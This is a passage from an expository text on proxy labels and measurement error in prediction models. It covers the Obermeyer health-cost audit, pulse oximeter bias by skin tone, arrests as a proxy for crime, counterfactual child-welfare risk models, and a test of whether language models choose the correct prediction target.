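Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and white patients with the same score. The score was about equally well calibrated for costs in both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5 per cent they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was not equally well calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

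The two results are consistent because the hospital and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less among people with the same specific conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Cost is therefore a proxy label with differential error, as spending was in the example of city and rural patients.

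Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments even when they have insurance, Black patients trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. The cost data cannot separate these causes, and whether the result amounts to discrimination is a further question.

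The researchers simulated a programme without the error to show how much it mattered. They compared the number of chronic conditions in a white patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more. They repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the patients whom the hospital would pick automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

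That often-quoted figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve. The swaps relied on patients' actual conditions in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no algorithm could know in advance. They also went in only one direction, because a sick white patient below the line never replaced a healthier Black patient above it. Any imperfect score leaves some sick Black patients below the line and some healthier white patients above it, so swaps like these would raise the Black share even if the score worked equally well for both groups.

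### Changing the label

A second experiment better shows what a new label could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

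| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Because nothing else changed, the label must have caused the difference. The models differed much less on the usual performance measures. Each was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but the others were never more than 4.4 percentage points behind. A developer who compared only these figures would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered. A later reanalysis of the health-cost data varied the features instead of the label.

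Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimated how many records a model needs to learn what the high-risk patients in a group look like. When they defined high risk by total costs, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When they defined it by chronic conditions, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. This is weaker evidence about measurement error, because two groups can have similar records and still differ in how well those records reflect their health.

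Doctors could in principle have corrected the score, because they decided whether most patients joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each level of the score, 18.3 per cent would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the error, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent.

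The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The remaining excess may come from the costs still in the index, and some of it could come from random error, since the model ignores race and Black patients were sicker on average.

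This was a test on existing data, and the paper describes deploying the change as a goal for a future version. The researchers were still working with the company when Scientific American published *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019). Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to the magazine.

### How a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen

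A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Measuring this directly requires a blood sample from an artery and a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter.

The clip works because haemoglobin changes colour. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared. The clip shines both through the finger, at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometres. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through rises and falls with the pulse. The device divides the pulsing part of each signal by the total and compares the two:

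$$R = \frac{\text{pulsing red} \,/\, \text{total red}}{\text{pulsing infrared} \,/\, \text{total infrared}}$$

A higher $R$ means less oxygen. The device converts $R$ into a percentage using a curve the manufacturer fitted to measurements from volunteers.

The effect of skin colour does not fully cancel out in practice, although in theory it should. If melanin, the pigment in skin, blocks half of the red light, it should halve both the pulsing part and the total, so $R$ should stay the same. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, explains that pigment probably changes the relationship between the light that gets through and the oxygen level.

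Laboratory studies had pointed to a problem with oximeters for decades, but it drew little attention until 2020, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They looked at hospital patients whose oximeters read between 92 and 96 per cent, which suggests no emergency. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, blood samples showed saturation below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the Black patients and 3.6 per cent of the white patients. Carolyn Hendrickson, who later led another study, told Healio (2025) that the letter set off more research in two years than the previous two decades had.

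The letter had two weaknesses. It compared patients with the same reading, so part of the gap could have arisen because Black patients had lower oxygen on average, even if the devices worked equally well for everyone. It also used race as a proxy for skin colour, and the two can differ widely. Of the 100 Brazilian patients in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026), 79 described themselves as white, but measurements of the skin on the back of the hand put 65 in the two darkest categories.

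### Comparing oximeters with arterial blood

The EXAKT study avoided both weaknesses. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five cheap models that England's National Health Service had lent to covid patients at home. They recruited 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, where staff were already taking arterial blood, and recorded oximeter readings immediately before each sample, giving 11,018 pairs of measurements. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records the colour of reflected light, and compared patients who had the same true saturation.

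All five models read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high, much like the predictions of wealth from satellite images. At any saturation, they also read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This difference made readings for dark-skinned patients more accurate when saturation was high, because it offset the tendency to read too low, but when saturation was low it increased the overestimation, which is the dangerous kind of error.

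An error of about a point can matter because the health service had told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. Martin and colleagues counted how often the reading was above 94 when the true saturation was 92 or lower. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9 per cent of cases for a patient with light skin and in 7.6 to 62.2 per cent for one with dark skin. The rate for dark skin was between 2.3 and 7.1 times as high. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

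A small shift in the average reading has a large effect here because a threshold turns each reading into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92 and the device's random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16 per cent of readings will be above 94 if they average 92, and about 31 per cent if they average 93.

Manufacturers' usual measure of accuracy barely registers such a shift. It is the root mean square error, which combines systematic and random error:

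$$A_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the random error}}$$

With a random error of 2.5 points and no bias, $A_{\mathrm{RMS}}$ is 2.5. Adding a bias of one point raises it only to about 2.7, still within the limit of 3 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set in its 2013 guidance. Martin and colleagues accordingly found no consistent relationship between skin tone and $A_{\mathrm{RMS}}$, even though the rates of missed low oxygen differed so much.

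The EquiOx study, which Hendrickson presented in 2025, shows how an average can mislead. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), it compared oximeter readings with arterial blood in 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. The typical reading was 1.7 points too low. Readings were about half a point higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin, so they were closer to the truth on average. But one reading in five was too high, which can hide dangerously low oxygen, and these high readings were more common in patients with dark skin.

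### Studies that found no effect of skin tone

Some researchers dispute the link between skin tone and oximeter error. Barros and colleagues tested three oximeters on 100 patients in Brazil and found no statistically significant relationship between skin tone and error. Older age and lower oxygen saturation predicted the errors better. They also argue that in studies covering many hospitals, a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between patients if poorer hospitals have worse equipment and sicker patients and also treat more people with dark skin.

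However, the study had only ten patients in the darkest category, too few to confirm or rule out an effect of the size that EXAKT found. For two of the three devices, the best estimate was that readings were about 2 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, more than EXAKT found for any model. The confidence intervals ran from nearly 5 points higher on dark skin to almost 1 point lower. When the researchers used the colour of the fingertip instead of the back of the hand, the estimates changed sign, and the intervals again included zero.

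Martin and colleagues mention an earlier study of 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand that also found no effect of skin tone on oximeter error, and another of 394 intensive care patients that found one. Both relied on people's judgement of skin tone. Random error in those judgements would make any effect look smaller than it is, so a null result from such a study is weaker evidence than one from a study that measured skin tone with an instrument.

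Devices also differ, so one may perform well where others do not. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports on a study of 50 intensive care patients in which a Masimo hospital oximeter missed no cases of dangerously low oxygen. Masimo itself announced the result. Finding no missed cases among 50 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, and the upper limit for the dark-skinned patients alone would be higher.

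Errors in oximeter readings can also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night, partly by drops in the oximeter reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study that identified breathing events from airflow and checked how many also met the oxygen standard. The proportion was about 20 per cent lower in Black than in white participants. Either oximeter error or a real difference in how far oxygen falls during an event could explain this, and airflow alone cannot distinguish the two.

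### What regulators have done

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended but did not require that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25 per cent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the guidance.

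The FDA warned the public about the problem in February 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. According to Martin and colleagues, the draft recommends testing each device on at least 150 people, measuring their skin tone with both an instrument and a colour chart, and checking how far the error varies with skin tone. The current international standard requires only ten people and does not mention skin tone, though it is under revision. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA also asked manufacturers to re-examine oximeters it had already cleared.

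Martin and colleagues doubt that the draft is strict enough. They say it would accept a difference of 1.5 points between very light and very dark skin, which is near the top of the range they found and was associated with large differences in missed diagnoses. Barros and colleagues give the limit as 2 points, which would be looser still. A limit on the rate of missed low oxygen would address the harm more directly, but testing it would take many more readings at low saturation.

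The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year.

### Knee pain and radiologists' grades

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used patients' reports of pain to question a medical proxy, the grade that radiologists give knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The grading scale, called Kellgren–Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4 and dates from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may miss damage that causes pain.

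Researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays from a large American study of osteoarthritis. They used the pain that patients reported in each knee as the label, instead of the usual radiologist's grade.

The researchers then asked how much of the racial gap in pain disappears among patients with equally damaged knees. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the gap, while differences in the model's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be about 9 points among patients with the same grade and about 6 among patients with the same prediction. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The researchers also found that the model's improvement over the grades depended on training it on a diverse group of patients.

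So the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades missed, and the grades missed more of it for Black patients. More than half of the gap remained, which could come from damage that X-rays do not show or from causes outside the knee. Image models can often recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, so a model could also shrink the gap by predicting more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. Evidence that the model predicts differences in pain among patients of the same race, or between one person's two knees, is therefore more convincing than the smaller gap alone.

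### When the "truth" is another measure

One objection to these studies is that diagnosed conditions and reported pain are themselves measures. Obermeyer and colleagues counted illnesses that doctors had recorded, which excludes any the doctors missed. If the comparison measure has a differential error of its own, a gap between it and the score may be due as much to that error as to error in the score.

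The medical records in the health-cost study show 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for white patients. Errors in the records could create a false gap only by exaggerating Black patients' illnesses relative to white patients'. The records probably understate Black patients' illnesses instead, because people who see doctors less often usually have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the recorded one.

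A second measure that does not share the weaknesses of the first can also help. Obermeyer and colleagues looked at blood pressure and laboratory tests, which do not depend on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher and worse results for diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. These measures are not fully independent of the diagnoses, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no test results either. But it is hard to think of an error that would make all of these results look worse for Black patients if their health were no different.

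These replies support the direction of the finding better than its exact size. Diagnoses are also an imperfect label. A model trained to predict recorded conditions will still underestimate need among people with undiagnosed illnesses, though probably by less than a model that predicts costs. A simple count of conditions also weights mild high blood pressure the same as heart failure.

Even a perfect measure of illness might not be the right target. The programme is meant to help people, and hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most. But some very sick patients may gain less from an extra nurse than patients with fewer conditions. Testing this would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme. The programme could also distort the comparison if it had already improved the health of the patients it admitted. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and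 found no sign of an effect large enough to matter.

The knee pain model's only input is the X-ray, so differences in how groups describe the same pain would mislead it only if the image revealed who tends to report more or less, for example by revealing race. If that tendency is unrelated to anything in the image, it acts as random error in the label, which averages out over many patients. There is also good reason to trust patients over the grade, because relieving pain is a large part of what treatment is for, and nobody is better placed to report pain than the patient.

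The oximeter studies check their estimates against arterial blood, which is much closer to the truth than diagnoses or reported pain. One weakness of these studies is the measurement of skin tone, which has no agreed standard. EXAKT measured skin colour on the hand, although the oximeter's light passes through the finger. In the Brazilian study, the colours of the back of the hand and the fingertip had a correlation of only 0.23.

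Researchers can only get arterial blood from certain people. EXAKT tested home-use devices on intensive care patients, who often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the effect of skin tone worse. Manufacturers have the opposite problem because they test on healthy volunteers. Hendrickson told the American College of Cardiology that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in those volunteers.

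## Estimating what nobody records: crime, harm to children and outcomes under another decision

Researchers can measure a pulse oximeter's error by comparing its reading with an arterial blood sample. They have no such check on an estimate of someone's future crimes, because the police never hear of many offences and make arrests for only some of the rest. Harm to children at home is just as hard to observe, and nobody can observe what would have happened if an official had made a different decision. Researchers studying these targets have to combine incomplete records with assumptions about what the records leave out.

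### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Courts in most American states use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but developers train and test these scores mainly on re-arrests. Criminologists have long known that relying on re-arrests is a problem, and Liu and colleagues cite a warning from 1967. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that tests of these scores still often count re-arrests or new convictions, and that field studies rarely discuss how the data could distort their results.

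Some researchers have argued that arrests for violent crime are more trustworthy. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent offence, and the racial make-up of the people they arrest roughly matches what victims report in surveys. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined this argument using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both Black or white. The records include incidents that never led to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often police arrested the offender.

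| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 per cent in Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of the state's incidents with a Black offender and 5 per cent of those with a white offender, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points lower for Black offenders.

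Fogliato and colleagues then adjusted for details of each incident, such as the victim's injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. For assault, this removed almost all of the racial gap in arrests. The gap also varied with the victim's race. Police were generally more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one when the victim was white. When the victim was Black, the difference was smaller, and for rape and simple assault it reversed.

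The records don't show what causes these patterns. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, and agencies may record incidents differently. Whatever the cause, a score trained on re-arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending in Memphis. It could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes.

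The police records are incomplete, since victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. They also leave out drug offences, which usually have no victim to report them and are discovered when police look for them. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that people from racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences. So arrests may understate Black people's offending relative to white people's for one kind of crime and overstate it for another, and no single correction for race would work for both.

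### How much arrest data distort risk scores

Criminologists have studied racial differences in arrest extensively, but *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) found that few researchers had tried to measure how much these differences bias risk scores.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) calculates four currently used risk scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex, of similar age and with similar arrests, Black people's scores were higher than white people's by 0.5 to 2.8 per cent of each score's range, which seems modest.

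The researchers then estimated the offences missing from the records. In national surveys, people report their own drug use and drunk driving, and victims describe the people who harmed them. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to an arrest in each group. Dividing arrests by this rate gives the number of offences, so if a group has 100 arrests for an offence and one offence in 20 leads to an arrest, the group has committed about 2,000. The researchers assigned some of the missing offences to people in their data, then compared people with similar estimated offences instead of similar arrests. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 per cent of the range.

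It grew because Black men in the surveys were more likely than white men to be arrested for the same drug and driving offences. The same conduct leads to different records and so to different scores, as with Corbett-Davies and Goel's two drug sellers.

The larger figures depend on the surveys and on how the researchers allocated the missing offences. If Black and white respondents differ in how openly they report drug use, the estimated arrest rates are wrong. A gap between people with the same past offences is also weaker evidence of error than a gap between people with the same future offences, which nobody has measured. The study shows that matching people on arrests can hide a large disparity, but its estimate of the disparity's size is uncertain.

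### Checks that do not need the target

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several ways to test a proxy when nobody can observe the target, such as training a model on one proxy and testing it on others. *Man and machine* treats outcomes such as failure to appear in court as more reliable than arrest data, because they do not depend on how heavily police patrol an area. Using these outcomes avoids relying on several measures that all share the flaws of arrest data, but a person who misses a court date may pose no danger to anyone.

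A sensitivity analysis calculates how large the measurement error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If police re-arrest 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, the first group has the higher rate of reoffending unless police catch its reoffenders at least one and a half times as often as the second group's. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

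Guerdan and colleagues also describe the oracle test, a thought experiment from research on child welfare. The test is to imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider which concerns would remain. A perfect predictor of arrests would still rate one drug user as riskier than another if police were more likely to arrest the first.

### When a model should have fewer features

Developers often give a model every feature they have, assuming that useful features improve its predictions and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the target in the other.

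Their main example is a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose two districts have the same mix of offenders: half commit four offences a year and half commit one. Each offence has a one in two chance of leading to an arrest in the heavily policed district, and a one in four chance in the lightly policed district. Among people with exactly one arrest last year, a third are frequent offenders in the heavily policed district, compared with 63 per cent in the lightly policed district, where a frequent offender is more likely to avoid arrest for three offences out of four.

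If nobody's habits change, the people from the heavily policed district will average 2.0 offences and 1.0 arrests next year, and those from the lightly policed district will average 2.9 offences and 0.7 arrests. A model that predicts arrests and uses the district as an input will therefore give the higher score to the people who offend less. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give everyone in this example the same score, which is less misleading.

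The correlations have opposite signs because an arrest record has two causes, offending and policing, which makes it what statisticians call a collider. Among people with the same record, heavier policing implies less offending.

For the general case, let $Y$ be the proxy label, $Y^*$ the target, $Z$ the extra feature and $X$ the other features. Adding $Z$ changes each person's prediction by

$$d = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$$

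and a few lines of algebra show that it changes the model's mean squared error on the target by

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[d\,Y^*]$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ is positive whenever $Z$ changes any predictions. Because $d$ averages zero among people with the same $X$, $\mathbb{E}[d\,Y^*]$ is positive if the changes tend to move predictions in the same direction as the target, and negative if they tend to move them in the opposite direction. If $\mathbb{E}[d\,Y^*]$ is zero or negative, adding the feature must increase the error. When the prediction is linear in $Z$, comparing the signs of the two correlations is enough.

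The usual advice is still right if the proxy is just the target plus independent noise, because $\mathbb{E}[d\,Y^*]$ then equals $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ and adding the feature reduces the error by $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$. Opposite signs are enough reason to drop a feature, but a feature that correlates with the proxy and the target in the same direction can still increase the error, if $\mathbb{E}[d\,Y^*]$ is less than half of $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$.

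### Two tests of the rule

Developers can calculate how a feature correlates with the proxy, but if nobody records the target, they have to assume how it correlates with that. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem when they applied the rule to 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They had data on re-arrests but not on reoffending, so they simulated it. They assumed that each person would reoffend with probability

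$$\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left(-1 - \frac{\text{age}}{100} + \frac{\text{past arrests}}{2} + \rho Z\right)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number into a probability and $Z$ is 1 if the arrest took place in a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise. The unknown number $\rho$ describes how such areas differ in offending among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. With $\rho = -0.5$, for example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests would have a 31 per cent chance of reoffending if the arrest was in a heavily policed area and a 43 per cent chance if it was elsewhere.

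The researchers trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those features plus the area. The model without the area was better at telling simulated reoffenders from the rest when $\rho$ was negative, and the model with the area was better when $\rho$ was sufficiently positive.

The case for leaving out the area therefore depends on the assumption that $\rho$ is negative, meaning that people arrested in heavily policed areas are less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere. The two-district example gives a reason to expect this. But police may concentrate on an area because its residents offend more, and if that effect is strong enough, $\rho$ is positive. The county's data cannot show whether $\rho$ is negative or positive. The simulation's weights for age and past arrests also come from a model of re-arrest, so apart from the effect of the area, reoffending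 in the simulation follows much the same pattern as re-arrest.

The researchers also tested the approach on a synthetic version of the records behind the health-cost audit by Obermeyer and colleagues. These data include a direct measure of health. They trained two models to predict a patient's future medical costs. One used 150 predictors, including age, sex, race and past costs, while the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. The researchers then checked how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

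The model with 128 predictors found more of these high-need patients, however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect who has good access to care, so using them makes the model worse at identifying need. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because the researchers did not have to invent the outcome. But they removed 22 predictors at once, so the test does not show which ones caused the harm.

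Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, argue that analysts can often do better than dropping a feature. If analysts know how the proxy arises, they can build that process into the model. In the two-district example, anyone who knew the arrest rates could divide the predicted arrests of 1.0 and 0.7 by one half and one quarter to get the right numbers of offences, apart from rounding. In their model of diabetes risk, Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that people without health insurance need worse symptoms before they get a diagnosis. They estimated how much worse using public health research on how common diabetes is.

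The method requires information that the data do not contain. Researchers can get it for diabetes by testing a sample of people, but for crime they would need to know how offending differs between neighbourhoods, which is close to what they wanted to find out. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest that analysts who lack this information try a range of assumptions and see how much the predictions change.

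### How past decisions get into the record

A record shows only what happened after the decision someone actually made. Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show how this can distort a proxy label. The diagram includes the features $X$ that the model can use, other information $Z$ that only the human decision-maker has, the decision $D$, the target $Y^*$ and the proxy $Y$. Arrows run from $X$ and $Z$ to $D$ because the decision-maker uses both. If the decision can change the outcome, arrows also run from $D$ to $Y^*$ and $Y$.

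When a model counts the calories in a photographed meal, there are no arrows from $D$ to the outcomes, because the answer does not depend on what anyone does with it. The only problem in the diagram is then measurement error. With the arrows, there are four more:

- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome, as when tutoring helps a pupil to pass an exam.
- Selective labels: some outcomes appear only after one decision. A court can see whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them.
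- Selection bias: the people who received one decision differ from those who received another.
- Confounding: something the model cannot see, such as a caller's tone of voice, is related to both the decision and the outcome.

### Predicting the risk to a child without an investigation

Child-welfare agencies in the United States receive over 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse and neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to investigate the family or "screen out" the call. The worker needs to know how much danger the child would face if nobody investigated. But the record shows what happened to each family after past workers decided, and many of the families in the most danger received an investigation and help.

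Suppose that 60 per cent of calls about one kind of family would lead to another call within six months if nobody investigated, and 10 per cent if someone did. If workers investigated 80 per cent of these families, the records will show new calls about $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 10 = 20$ per cent of them. Suppose also that a less worrying kind of family has a risk of 30 per cent without an investigation and 10 per cent with one, and that workers investigated 10 per cent of these families. The records will show new calls about $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 10 = 28$ per cent of them. A model trained on all the records will rank the less worrying families as the greater risk, because workers investigated most of the more worrying families and so prevented many of the new calls about them.

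Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose training the model only on the calls that workers screened out. Write $T = 1$ if workers investigated and $T = 0$ if they did not, and let $Y(0)$ be what happens to a family without an investigation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T = 0]$$

The left side is the risk the worker wants to know, and the right side is in the records. In the example, nobody investigated 20 per cent of the worrying families, and those families show the true risk of 60 per cent.

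The equation holds under three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision made, and that investigating one family does not affect another. Positivity means that every kind of family had some chance of going without an investigation. Exchangeability means that the features include everything that influenced both the decision and the risk. Nobody can test this last assumption with the records alone. If workers screened out the families who sounded calmer on the phone, and those families were safer, the model will underestimate the risk to everyone else.

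### Results from Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues trained an ordinary model and one of the new kind on more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features. Both models predicted whether there would be another call about the family within six months. The ordinary model did better on the standard test, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes. This was to be expected, because when the new model predicts a high risk for a family and an investigation then makes that family safer, the test counts the prediction as a mistake.

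The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened to all the families without an investigation. The average risk, for example, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i) + \frac{1 - T_i}{1 - \hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat{s}_0(X)$ is the predicted risk without an investigation and $\hat{\pi}(X)$ is the estimated chance that workers would investigate. The formula starts with a prediction for every family and corrects it with the model's errors on the families whom nobody investigated. Families who were likely to get an investigation but did not count for more, because they stand in for similar families who did. This resembles prediction-powered inference, except that past workers, not the analyst, chose which cases have a known outcome.

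By this test, the new model ranked families better and gave better-calibrated estimates of the risk of another call if workers did not investigate. Those estimates were well calibrated for both Black and white families. The standard test had made the model look badly calibrated by race because workers were more likely to investigate Black families and investigations reduced the risk.

This test relies on the same assumptions as the new model, so Coston and colleagues also compared both models with what social workers later decided. Each model labelled half of all calls as high-risk, matching the share that workers investigated. The new model flagged 73 per cent of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home, while the ordinary model flagged about half, no better than picking calls at random. Given one investigated case that ended in removal and one that did not, the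 new model ranked the removal case higher 62 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 48 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the ordinary model estimated the wrong quantity, but weaker evidence that the new model is good enough to use, since 62 per cent is not much better than chance. Removals also reflect social workers' judgement, which may be mistaken. Another call is only a proxy for harm. Neighbours and teachers may report some families more readily than others, and training on screened-out calls does not correct for this.

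### When the proxy's error depends on the decision

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) studied both problems together in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. In the health-cost data, they found that among patients outside the care programme, 37 per cent of those without high need had high costs, and 39 per cent of those with high need did not have high costs. Among patients in the programme, the figures were 64 and 13 per cent. A likely reason is that closer supervision generates costs whether or not the patient is very ill.

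Fewer than 1% of patients were in the programme, so the difference hardly affects the averages for all patients and does not undermine the original audit. It would matter more if half the patients were enrolled.

Their correction removes false alarms in the same way as the one for mistaken disease labels, but it uses separate error rates for each decision. It also reweights the patients so that those who received each decision resemble the whole population. In experiments based on health care and employment trials, models that corrected for only one of the two problems were considerably less reliable.

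The basic version assumes that, for a given decision, the error rates are the same for all patients. That is doubtful here, because the audit showed that costs understate need more for Black patients. Guerdan and colleagues say that analysts can combine their method with others that let the rates vary between groups, but analysts still have to find out each group's rates.

### Asking language models to choose the target

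Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, which can leave the choice of target to the model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would notice decision dependency. Six were available in August 2026, and the researchers added five newer ones in September.

The tasks were to predict a patient's medical costs, a jobseeker's earnings, and new calls about a family. In each task, an agency wanted to find the people who would do worst without its help. Each request included a description of the data and ten sample rows, and the researchers varied the amount of guidance. They collected 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the code without running it, and its grades on targeting almost always matched a human author's in the samples the researchers checked.

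The table shows the share of responses whose code was meant to predict the outcome without intervention. The "context" columns cover requests that explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when the agency would use the predictions, but did not name that outcome as the target.

| Task | August models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | August models, context | Newer models, context |
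|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

In both sets of models, 99 to 100 per cent of responses were correct when the request specified the target, the assumption and the procedure.

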